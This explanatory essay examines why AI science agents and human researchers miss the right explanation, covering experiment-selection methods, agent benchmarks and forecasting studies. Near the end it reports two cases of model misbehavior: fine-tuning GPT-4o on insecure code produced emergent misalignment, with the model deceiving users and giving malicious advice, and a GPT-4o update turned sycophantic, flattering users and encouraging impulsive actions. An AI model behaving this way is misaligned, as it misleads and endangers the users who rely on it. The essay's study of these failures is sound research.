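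The estimate assumes that the logged failures are independent and come from the same source as future ones. Thirty reports of one incident would break this assumption, as would a change to the model. So would a log compiled by paid workers or a bandit search, because these deliberately look for certain failures. Even in a log of ordinary use, confident errors rarely appear if people check only uncertain predictions, and the 6% then describes only the kinds of failure that people notice.

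The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts failures into kinds. It is zero if the analyst sorts the 200 failures into three broad kinds with many examples each, and 100% if the analyst treats every failure as unique. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts language model errors automatically, with a default limit of 25 categories. With 25 kinds, at most 24 of the 200 failures could be one-offs, so the estimate can't exceed 12%. The list of kinds is itself a hypothesis space, and the Good–Turing estimate can't show whether it is badly drawn up.

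*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen situations to those with few examples. It studies wearable sensors that track activities such as walking. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt gave 44 situations, and dividing these by intensity of movement gave 78. Because the data stayed the same, a larger share of the model's use then fell into situations with too few examples. In a still finer division of another dataset, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. The model may still handle many rare situations correctly by treating them like common ones, so this figure isn't its failure rate.

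### Where a model fails and which rule it lacks

Finding a group of errors doesn't identify the missing rule. If the animal classifier fails on white dogs, it may be using color, but it may also be using a background that white dogs share with cats. Changing only the dogs' color would help distinguish these explanations. SAIA runs experiments of this kind to find the rule the model uses, but even a correct answer doesn't identify the rule it should use.

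The repair also depends on why the model lacks the better rule. Adding white dogs to the training data would probably fix the animal classifier, because it can already express a rule based on noses and whiskers. More training would not teach the car to pull over only for ambulances, because its sensors give the same reading for ambulances and white cars. A useful test is to retrain the model with many examples from the failing group and try it on new ones. If it still fails, the features, the set of rules it can express or the training method may be at fault. If it succeeds, the other groups need rechecking, because Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that fixing one blind spot often makes others worse.

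## Why can a learner that chooses its own experiments miss the right explanation?

A learner that runs its own experiments can collect evidence that would expose its mistakes, whereas a classifier trained without white dogs can't learn about them until someone supplies examples. AI agents that do science propose equations, choose what to measure next and revise the equations. But such a learner usually uses its existing models to choose the next experiment. If all of those models lack the same thing, their predictions may agree exactly where they are all wrong, which gives the learner no reason to measure there.

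### Measuring where the models disagree

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug might compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or it might attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Both explanations may fit the first measurements, but adding a large amount of that molecule can distinguish them because they predict different reaction rates. Measuring where the leading models disagree most is a standard strategy, and *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose every experiment in a system whose hypotheses come from a language model.

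The Bayesian version of the rule picks the experiment x with the highest expected information gain:

EIG(x) = average of [log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)].

Here θ is a candidate, y is a possible result, and p(y | x) is the average of the candidates' predictions. The outer average runs over the candidates and the results they predict. Suppose two candidates are equally probable. If both give an experiment a 90% chance of success, its expected gain is zero. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the expected gain is 0.53 bits, about half of the one bit needed to decide between them.

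Every probability in this formula comes from the candidate hypotheses. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), David MacKay pointed out that such criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that the rule can fail completely with only two possible experiments. In medical terms, suppose a drug changes blood pressure by an unknown amount θ, and under every candidate explanation it has no effect on heart rate. Measuring heart rate then has an expected information gain of zero, because no result could change the learner's beliefs about θ. Measuring blood pressure always has a positive expected gain. If the learner's initial variance for θ equals the noise variance of a single measurement, the first measurement has an expected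 gain of 0.5 bits and the hundredth still has 0.007. The learner therefore measures blood pressure forever and, if the drug does affect heart rate, never finds out.

Measuring wherever the model is most uncertain can make a wrong model worse. A learner that fits straight lines to y = x² between 0 and 1 is always most uncertain at one end of the range, because a small change in slope moves the ends of the line most. It therefore measures only at 0 and 1 and settles on the line y = x. That line has an average squared error of 1/30, six times that of the best line, y = x − 1/6. It also fits every measurement apart from noise, so no test on those data could reveal the curve.

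Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, observe that a learner of this kind relies on its model twice, once to choose the data and once to interpret them. Let f\* be the true rule, f_F the best-in-class model and f_n the fitted model. They split the fitted model's average squared error on the cases that matter into three terms:

average of (f_F − f\*)² + average of (f_n − f_F)² + 2 × average of (f_F − f\*)(f_n − f_F).

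For the line, these are 1/180, 1/36 and 0, which add up to 1/30. The choice of experiments affects only the last two terms. The last term is negative when the fitted model differs from the best one in a direction that offsets the best one's error. Tang and colleagues therefore choose experiments that are informative, resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and tend to push the fitted model in that direction. In their tests, this did better than aiming for informative experiments, representative ones or both. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found a simpler protection, which is to assume that the observations are noisier.

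### A peak that the starting data missed

Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, tested whether current AI agents run into this problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the equation that linked an output y to three inputs. The true equation was

y = 10x₁/(5 + x₁) × [1/(1 + x₂/2) + 0.279 exp(−(x₂ − c)²/(2 × 0.149²))] + noise.

The output rises and then levels off as x₁ increases, declines smoothly as x₂ increases, and doesn't depend on x₃. The exponential term adds a narrow peak centered at x₂ = c. Cang defined the peak region as the values of x₂ within 0.35 of c, which cover 7% of the range from 0 to 10. When x₁ is 40, the peak is 31 times as high as the standard deviation of the noise (σ), but the term always adds less than 2σ outside the region.

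Each agent had 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time. Both agents started each trial with the same four measured conditions, none in the peak region. In each of the 12 rounds that followed, the agent saw all the measurements so far and its best equations, proposed up to three new equations, and chose two new conditions, receiving two noisy readings for each. A separate program fitted the equations' parameters. A trial counted as solved if the agent's final equation predicted new points with errors no larger than about the noise level. The best smooth curve without a peak has errors about four to five times the noise level.

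Sonnet measured inside the peak region in 19 of the 32 trials (59%) and solved 7. GPT measured there in one trial and solved none. Choosing x₂ at random would have found the region more often, in about 82% of trials, because each choice has a 93% chance of missing it and all 24 choices miss with probability 0.93^24, or about 18%. Interval bisection, which repeatedly measures the midpoint of the widest unmeasured gap, entered the region in all 32 trials, but it had the advantage of searching only along x₂, the input that contains the peak.

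### How simplicity and disagreement combine

Two sensible rules worked together to keep the agents out of the peak region. The first is a preference for simple equations. The agents saw their equations ranked by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = χ² + k ln N,

where χ² is the sum of squared errors in units of the noise, k is the number of adjustable parameters and N is the number of readings. Lower is better. A peak needs three more parameters, for its height, center and width. After five rounds there are 28 readings, so these parameters add 3 × ln 28, or about 10, to the score. With no reading in the region, a peak there doesn't reduce χ² at all, so the equation that includes it ranks below the same equation without it. Before an agent had measured in the region, its top-ranked equation contained a clear peak in fewer than 1% of rounds.

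The remaining smooth equations differed mostly at low x₂, where the curve is steepest. The predictions of the top three differed most at or below about x₂ = 1 in 78% of Sonnet's rounds and 64% of GPT's. They differed most inside the peak region in only 0.8% and 2.0% of rounds, respectively, so an agent that always measured where the predictions differed most would hardly ever have measured in that region.

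GPT came close to doing that. In its median trial, the disagreement at the point it chose was 92% of the maximum anywhere, compared with 48% for Sonnet. But that maximum was typically only 0.68σ, less than the noise in a single reading. GPT was using its measurements to distinguish nearly identical curves, and it took 70% of them at x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 2.

It is less certain that following disagreement caused GPT's poor results. Cang gave both agents only the input ranges, the noise level and the goal, and assigned neither a rule for choosing experiments. The agents also differed in how many equations they submitted per trial, about 23 for GPT and 39 for Sonnet. Some of Sonnet's success came from choosing whole numbers for x₂, a habit that had nothing to do with the models. Both agents did this about four times out of five, and Sonnet tried most of the whole numbers from 0 to 10. It entered 19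 of the 23 peak regions that contained a whole number and none of the nine that didn't.

### What recovery required

Only a few of the runs entered the region and then found the equation, so Cang ran another 32 trials with Sonnet. Across all 64 trials, Sonnet entered the region in 32. It found the equation in 11 of those 32 and in none of the others.

Sonnet usually needed a strong reading to find the peak. In 19 trials, it took a reading where the peak was at least 10σ high, and in 16 of these it then added a peak to its top-ranked equation. It solved only two of the other 13 trials, where the peak was weaker at the points it measured, either because they were near the edge of the region or because x₁ was low. The BIC penalty alone doesn't seem to require such a strong signal, since two readings that are 5σ off the curve would add about 50 to χ². A smooth curve can bend to absorb some of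 that misfit, but part of the obstacle may be that Sonnet didn't propose a peak.

Sonnet also had to get the reading early enough to follow up, because one point in the region can't determine a peak's height, center and width. It solved 9 of the 11 trials in which it got a strong reading by Round 9, and none of the 8 in which its first strong reading came later. It solved all 10 trials in which it measured at least three values of x₂ in the region, 1 of the 5 with two values, and none of the 17 with one.

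In one successful trial, Sonnet measured a point near the edge of the region in Round 5, where the peak was only 1.6σ high, and kept its smooth curve. In Round 9, it tried x₂ = 3, where the peak was 15.7σ high. It proposed a peak in Round 10 and used its remaining measurements to find the shape. Sonnet was therefore able to propose equations with a peak throughout, but it rarely did so until a measurement showed that one was needed.

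The study used one synthetic system, and Cang placed the feature where the starting data would miss it. The agents couldn't run code or use a calculator, so they had to judge by eye where their equations disagreed. An agent that could plot its measurements might notice the gap. The results therefore show one way discovery can fail, but not how often this happens in real research.

### Was the right idea missing, or did the agent drop it?

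In Cang's trials, the agents mostly failed because they never saw the evidence. An agent can also see the evidence but never think of the right explanation, or think of it but fail to test it. Two larger benchmarks help separate these cases.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. An agent places test particles and watches them move for up to 16 rounds, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts motion. The best of the 11 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 36%.

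The researchers then examined the 50 runs on the 11 public worlds in which these two models' programs predicted badly, and assigned one main cause to each:

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the right idea but wrote the wrong code | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Saw the signal in the data but drew the wrong conclusion | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
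| Never considered the right class of hypothesis | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Missed the signal in the data | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By this count, a missing idea was the main cause of 16% of failures. But when Wiemann and colleagues sorted the same runs by the ability the agent lacked, the most common category was "consider the right kind of law", with 15 of the 50 runs (30%). The estimate therefore depends heavily on the categories used. They used Claude Opus 4.7 for the sorting, and it was also one of the two models tested, so it was classifying its own failures.

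Some runs can be described either as lacking the right idea or as ignoring evidence for it. In the world with invisible particles, no model ever proposed that they existed. Yet in one run, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three kinds of particle, every failed run ended with a law that treated all particles alike. In two of those runs, Opus had worked out from the data that the particles differed, but discarded the result as overfitting.

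*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) can more cleanly separate the effects of an agent's data from the effects of its ideas. Its benchmark has 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, such as ecology and chemical kinetics. In one ecology system, two populations compete only through two hidden resources. The agent chooses experiments within a limited budget and describes the system as a short program in a modeling language. The benchmark fits the program's coefficients and then scores its predictions under new conditions. The language can express every true program, so an agent never fails because the answer can't be written in it.

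The strongest model, GPT 6 Astra, solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. For each of the 490 failed attempts, the researchers took the true program without its coefficients and fitted it to the data that the agent had bought:

- In 268 attempts (55%), the fitted program passed the hidden tests, so the agent's data would have supported the right answer.
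- In another 180 (37%), it passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients, which an agent would not know.
- In the remaining 42 (9%), the data did not determine the coefficients.

Swapping data between agents also showed that better experiments alone would have fixed few of the failures. In systems that GPT 6 Astra solved, its program structure passed with a failing agent's data in 193 of 210 cases, while the failing agents' structures passed with Astra's data in only 11 of 197.

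In only 7 of the 720 attempts, an agent submitted a program that would have passed and then replaced it with one that failed. The agents usually lacked something more specific than a broad idea. In a network of twelve connected parts, for example, GPT 6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen connections. Astra gave the connections a response that levels off and passed with an error of 0.094, while DeepSeek made them linear and had an error of 0.97. Ji and colleagues also reran 18 systems that had hidden variables and let four of the agents observe those variables. The number of solved attempts rose from 8 to 17, but 55 of the 72 still failed.

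How often the right idea is missing depends on how much the idea has to specify. In DiscoverPhysics, the agents had considered roughly the right kind of law in most of the failed runs. In Unsatz, the agents often had the right variables or connections but hardly ever submitted good enough equations.

### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

An agent can't correct a wrong equation if it ignores results that contradict the equation. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science, such as identifying the ions in a solution. They labeled each step in a sample of the agents' records, for example as proposing a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. In 68% of these records, the agent didn't use a result it had gathered. In 53%, it stated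 a hypothesis without designing a test for it. In 71%, it never changed a belief, and in 26%, it revised a belief because evidence refuted it.

These figures count records in which something happened at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, which describes the 619 tasks that the researchers labeled. They don't measure how much of the evidence agents ignored or how many failures resulted from ignoring it. Agents left evidence unused more often in routine tasks with a set procedure (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), and an unused result may do no harm in a routine task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the records and agreed with human experts on about 96% of labels in a sample of 25 records.

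The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) were also older, and newer ones may use evidence better. In Cang's trials, Sonnet 5.5 usually revised its equation after a strong reading, though the task displayed each equation's errors, which made the misfit hard to miss. In Unsatz, the newer models had a related weakness: they relied too heavily on the fit to data they already had. In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, the final program predicted worse than an earlier one. In one ecology system, DeepSeek's last revision cut its error on the purchased data by 76% but raised its error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126, because the new equation made a population grow without limit under conditions that DeepSeek had never tried.

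A learner can have these faults and still produce an answer that looks correct. The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed.

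No study has yet measured all of these failures in the same runs, so their rates can't be added or ranked. Ríos-García and colleagues' sample may include agents that ignored a result and still solved the task, but the failure counts in DiscoverPhysics and Unsatz exclude successful runs.

### Spreading experiments over the gaps

Cang recommends spreading the early experiments over wide unmeasured gaps, then concentrating on any anomaly. Interval bisection had entered the peak region in 30 of the 32 trials by Round 6, which would have left time for follow-up. An agent could also keep using disagreement to choose some of its experiments. If it picked half of its 24 conditions at random, it would still enter the region in about 58% of trials. However, the simple searches in Cang's study did not fit any equations, so the study shows that they would reach the peak, but not that an agent would solve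 more trials with their data.

Choosing experiments where candidate models disagree can work better than spreading experiments out. Ma and colleagues compared several strategies on 400 simulated systems, each with a mechanism missing from the learner's initial model, such as a response that levels off or a dependence on past states. With up to 32 experiments, a learner that followed disagreement identified the mechanism exactly in 58% of systems, compared with 47% for one that spread its experiments out. Wiemann and colleagues also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they designed themselves than with randomly placed particles.

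The type of omission probably explains much of the difference. Cang's peak can't be detected from outside a small region, so the main difficulty is running an experiment inside it. A response that levels off affects results over a wide range, and the harder task is to find an experiment that distinguishes it from other explanations.

Covering the gaps also gets much harder as the number of inputs grows. If Cang's peak had been confined to 7% of the range of each of the three inputs, a random experiment would have had a 0.034% chance of hitting it, and 24 random experiments would have had less than a 1% chance of hitting it even once.

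### Letting a language model propose and a program compare

Agents that have good data but choose the wrong equation need a different remedy. In Yuh and colleagues' system, Bayesian Model Discovery, a language model proposes general forms of equation, and a separate program does the statistics. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program fits every equation in the current pool to the data and calculates how probable each one is relative to the others.
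2. The language model sees these probabilities and the residuals, and proposes new equations.
3. The program fits the new equations too, and keeps those that the data support best.
4. It chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain about both the form of the equation and its parameters.

On four sets of simulated problems, the system had a lower final prediction error than both direct prediction by a language model and earlier AI agents. In one run, the initial pool lacked the true equation. The language model had proposed it by the ninth observation, and it soon became the most probable candidate.

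Yuh and colleagues tested what the statistics contributed by giving Claude Opus 5.5 20 observations and a fixed list of 12 equations that included the true one. Choosing and fitting the equation numerically produced less than a quarter of the error of Opus's direct predictions. The numerical method picked the true equation 84.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% for Opus. On one set of problems, the numerical method raised this rate from 18.5% to 63.0%, but on another it reduced the rate from 90.0% to 78.6%.

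This remedy still depends on what the language model proposes, as Yuh and colleagues acknowledge. The system also uses the pool's predictions to choose its experiments, so it could fail in the way Cang describes. If the pool contained a curve with a peak at an unknown position, an experiment in an unmeasured gap would have some expected value. But the language model would have to propose the peak before any reading suggested one, which Cang's agents rarely did.

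Different language models may also leave out the same hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had posted preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in their own papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 people. Every model was far less likely than human researchers to propose that an expected effect was absent. Models without a reasoning step also tended to propose similar hypotheses, while reasoning models produced a wider range. Even a varied set of hypotheses from one model could therefore lack the hypothesis that there is no effect.

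### Rejecting the whole list

A learner that can't be sure its list of explanations is complete needs a way to conclude that all of them are wrong. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) argues that existing AI systems for science give no verifiable signal that this is the case. Ma and colleagues built such a signal into their method, which chooses a possible change to the model together with an experiment that would show whether the change is necessary.

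The experiment has to be able to rule out every parameter setting of the current model at once. Suppose every candidate assumes that a metal conducts heat equally well when hot and when cold. Measurements at one temperature will always fit some candidate, so only measurements at both can refute them all. When Ma and colleagues let the model's parameters differ between experiments while scoring possible experiments, the share of mechanisms their method identified fell from 89.5% to 70.5%.

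As results come in, the method calculates

E is the probability that the changed model assigned to the results in advance, divided by the highest probability that any setting of the current model assigns to them in hindsight.

The learner rejects its first model when E reaches 40. The comparison uses hindsight in the current model's favor, so if that model is correct, E has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, however often the learner checks. The threshold rises for each later model, which keeps the total chance of rejecting a correct model below 5%.

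With this method, the learner identified the missing mechanism in 89.5% of the 400 systems, compared with 79.5% when it used the same test but chose the changes and the experiments separately. Ma and colleagues then tested the learner on 200 systems whose missing mechanism was not among the changes it could make. It correctly reported that its list of changes was insufficient in 88% of them, and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%.

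The researchers had trained the method on 2,000 simulated systems with similar kinds of omission, and its experiments were easy to run and repeat. The method also had to find an experiment on which the current model fails. In Cang's task, a change that adds a peak in the right place would point the learner to the gap. Without that change or some exploration of its own, the learner could keep testing the smooth part of the curve, where the current model is already correct.

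## Do research teams overlook explanations of the systems they build?

People who study AI systems also work from a limited set of explanations and can fail to notice that it is incomplete. Psychologists have shown this kind of failure in experiments with laypeople and professionals. There is less evidence about AI research teams. Experts have failed to foresee at least one important result about how language models learn. When OpenAI released a flawed update to GPT-4o in 2025, however, people at the company had already discussed the problem but had no launch test for it.

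### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call these diagrams essential for evaluating complex systems and test whether people notice missing branches.

Their full tree had six named branches for problems that can stop a car from starting: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Other groups saw a tree with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

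People who allowed for the missing branches would have moved their whole share to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the pruned tree | "Other" if the whole missing share had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Laypeople; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
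| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from estimates by people who saw the full tree, so it measures consistency between groups, not how often cars break down.

The first group of laypeople answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Deleting the three missing branches from the full-tree estimates and rescaling the rest to total 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "other". The group's actual estimates were 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. The match was less close for the other pruned tree.

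The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while laypeople who saw the same tree moved 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics, and their estimate for "other" was still less than half of what it should have been.

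In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall, so leaving out a cause can make the whole system look safer.

These results don't prove that people couldn't think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and count it under a listed one (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Only availability is a gap in a person's own thinking, but misplaced trust can also lead a team to overlook causes if its members all work from one person's list.

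Professional engineers have left out branches with serious consequences. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Its designers meant the five emergency cooling systems to be independent but did not separate the control cables, and a single fire damaged all five systems.

### Tests that could not expose the mistake

People can also keep a wrong explanation because of the tests they choose. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told students that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set followed the rule, and they announced their answer when they felt sure. A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time and announced the guess. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", and only 6 of the 29 students got it right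 on their first announcement.

Many psychologists took this as evidence that people try to confirm their beliefs instead of testing them. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued instead that people use a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where they expect the answer "yes". Such a test can still refute a guess, because the answer may be "no". The strategy failed in Wason's task because every set that goes up by two is also increasing, so no positive test could get a "no". A student who tried 1, 2, 3, expecting a "no", would have learned that the guess was too narrow.

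Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often the better choice when the property being investigated is rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 5% of prompts, and a team suspects that the cause is any mention of medicine, which also occurs in 5% of prompts. Only half of the medical prompts actually produce dangerous answers, and the rest of the dangerous answers come from other prompts. A random medical prompt then has a 50% chance of contradicting the team's explanation, compared with 2.6% for a random non-medical prompt. The team would be right to start with medical prompts, but if it tested only those, it would miss the other half of the dangerous answers.

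All of Wason's students could have understood the rule "increasing numbers", so their language didn't exclude it. They stopped searching because all their results fit the rule they already had, much as Cang's agents kept measuring the smooth part of a curve.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a problem similar to that of Wason's students, even though they have whole careers to think rather than one short session. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they know, which is reliable only if they have considered the true theory.

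Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit the evidence of their time well and that later scientists accepted. For example, Darwin proposed that parts of a parent's body produce particles that pass to its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material, an idea that later biologists adopted. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

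The philosopher Michael Devitt replied that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. A related reply is that far more people now look for alternatives. Stanford answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to pursue unusual theories. Other critics, including Anjan Chakravartty, defend only the parts of a theory that are responsible for its successes, since these often survive when the rest is replaced. This position is reasonable, but those parts are easier to identify after the theory has been replaced. Someone using a misspecified regression has the same difficulty knowing which coefficients to trust.

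In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued that a failed search for alternatives can support a theory. If scientists have looked hard and found none, there are probably fewer to find, which makes the existing theory more likely to be right. The paper's proof of this assumes, among other things, that we are uncertain how many alternatives exist.

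Failing to find alternatives to a theory supports it more when the search was better. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or four, and that if it has four, all five theories are equally likely to be right. The theory then starts with a 60% chance of being right. If scientists had a 30% chance of finding each alternative that exists, finding none raises this to about 85%. If they had a 2% chance, it rises only to about 62%. Stanford's historical work suggests that the chance of finding an alternative can be low. So if nobody in a short team meeting can think of another explanation, that is weak evidence for the current one, especially if everyone there has similar training.

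### A training result that experts did not expect

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes deceived users, gave malicious advice or praised Nazis when responding on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Evans describes what may be the same survey in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The researchers asked people to predict the outcome without saying they had found anything surprising, and respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted it.

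A survey of this kind shows that experts did not expect a result, but it does not show that they could not have thought of it. If the questions listed broad misbehavior as a possible outcome, the experts had considered it and thought it unlikely, but if the questions were open-ended, it may never have occurred to them.

Evans's team didn't predict the result either. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that they found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behavior. Evans was skeptical at first, and the team considered whether the training had simply damaged the model and made its answers random. To test this, they trained the model on almost identical requests with secure code as the answers. That model misbehaved only perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. The misbehavior also mostly disappeared when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for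 example to teach a class on computer security. Insecure code alone therefore didn't explain the effect, which seemed to depend on giving such code to users who hadn't asked for it.

The experts presumably knew that a model could generalize in more than one way, but they misjudged its inductive bias, meaning how it would tend to generalize. The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "behave badly". Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow rule if researchers add a suitable penalty to the training. But the general rule fits the data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances.

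### How well do researchers predict experiments?

Measuring how often researchers are wrong requires testing their predictions on many experiments, including unsurprising ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked 25 specialists in language processing which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. A pair might be, for example, two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The specialists, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in total and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

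The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would give. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset. GPT-4.1 got 64.4% right after they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, but without that training it was also close to chance.

Individual specialists agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared blind spot. Each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people guessing at random would each agree with it 69% of the time on average.

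The same caution applies to *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which tested 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users. The participants predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time. Their most confident predictions were no more accurate, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. The paper concludes that pooling predictions didn't help because the experts shared the error, but pooling also wouldn't help if they were guessing independently.

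Subject experts can make worse forecasts than generalists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people predicted the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to language models would complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Virologists were further off than superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records. The virologists' median forecast for the internet-only group was 30%.

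But forecasters did well on some other questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. A benchmark measures a defined quantity, often with a past trend that forecasters can extend. The researchers who trained a model on insecure code had no such trend for unrelated misbehavior.

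AI systems now choose some machine learning experiments, so their predictions matter too. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the results. All five models underestimated large effects.

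That underestimate is not a sign of a blind spot, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that vary less than the results do. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster accounts for 49% of the variance, its predictions will rise by 0.49 on average for each unit that the actual effect rises. Opus's predictions rose by 0.61, so they were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

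In all of these studies, the researchers told the forecasters which ideas or outcomes to consider. The results therefore show how well people and models judge possibilities they are given, but not how often they fail to think of a possibility on their own.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the company's own testing failed in one case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

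The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model in several ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
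- Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked with the model to judge how it behaved, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test.

The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

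Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Within days of the launch, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem and then restored the earlier version.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. The company also had research under way on related problems, such as emotional reliance. But it did not track sycophancy in any of its launch tests.

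The A/B test was a poor way to find the fault because it measured approval, which the training had also rewarded. Statisticians have the same problem when they fit a model's mean to the data and then use that mean to check the model. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the update, but it would not have shown whether they liked it because it flattered them.

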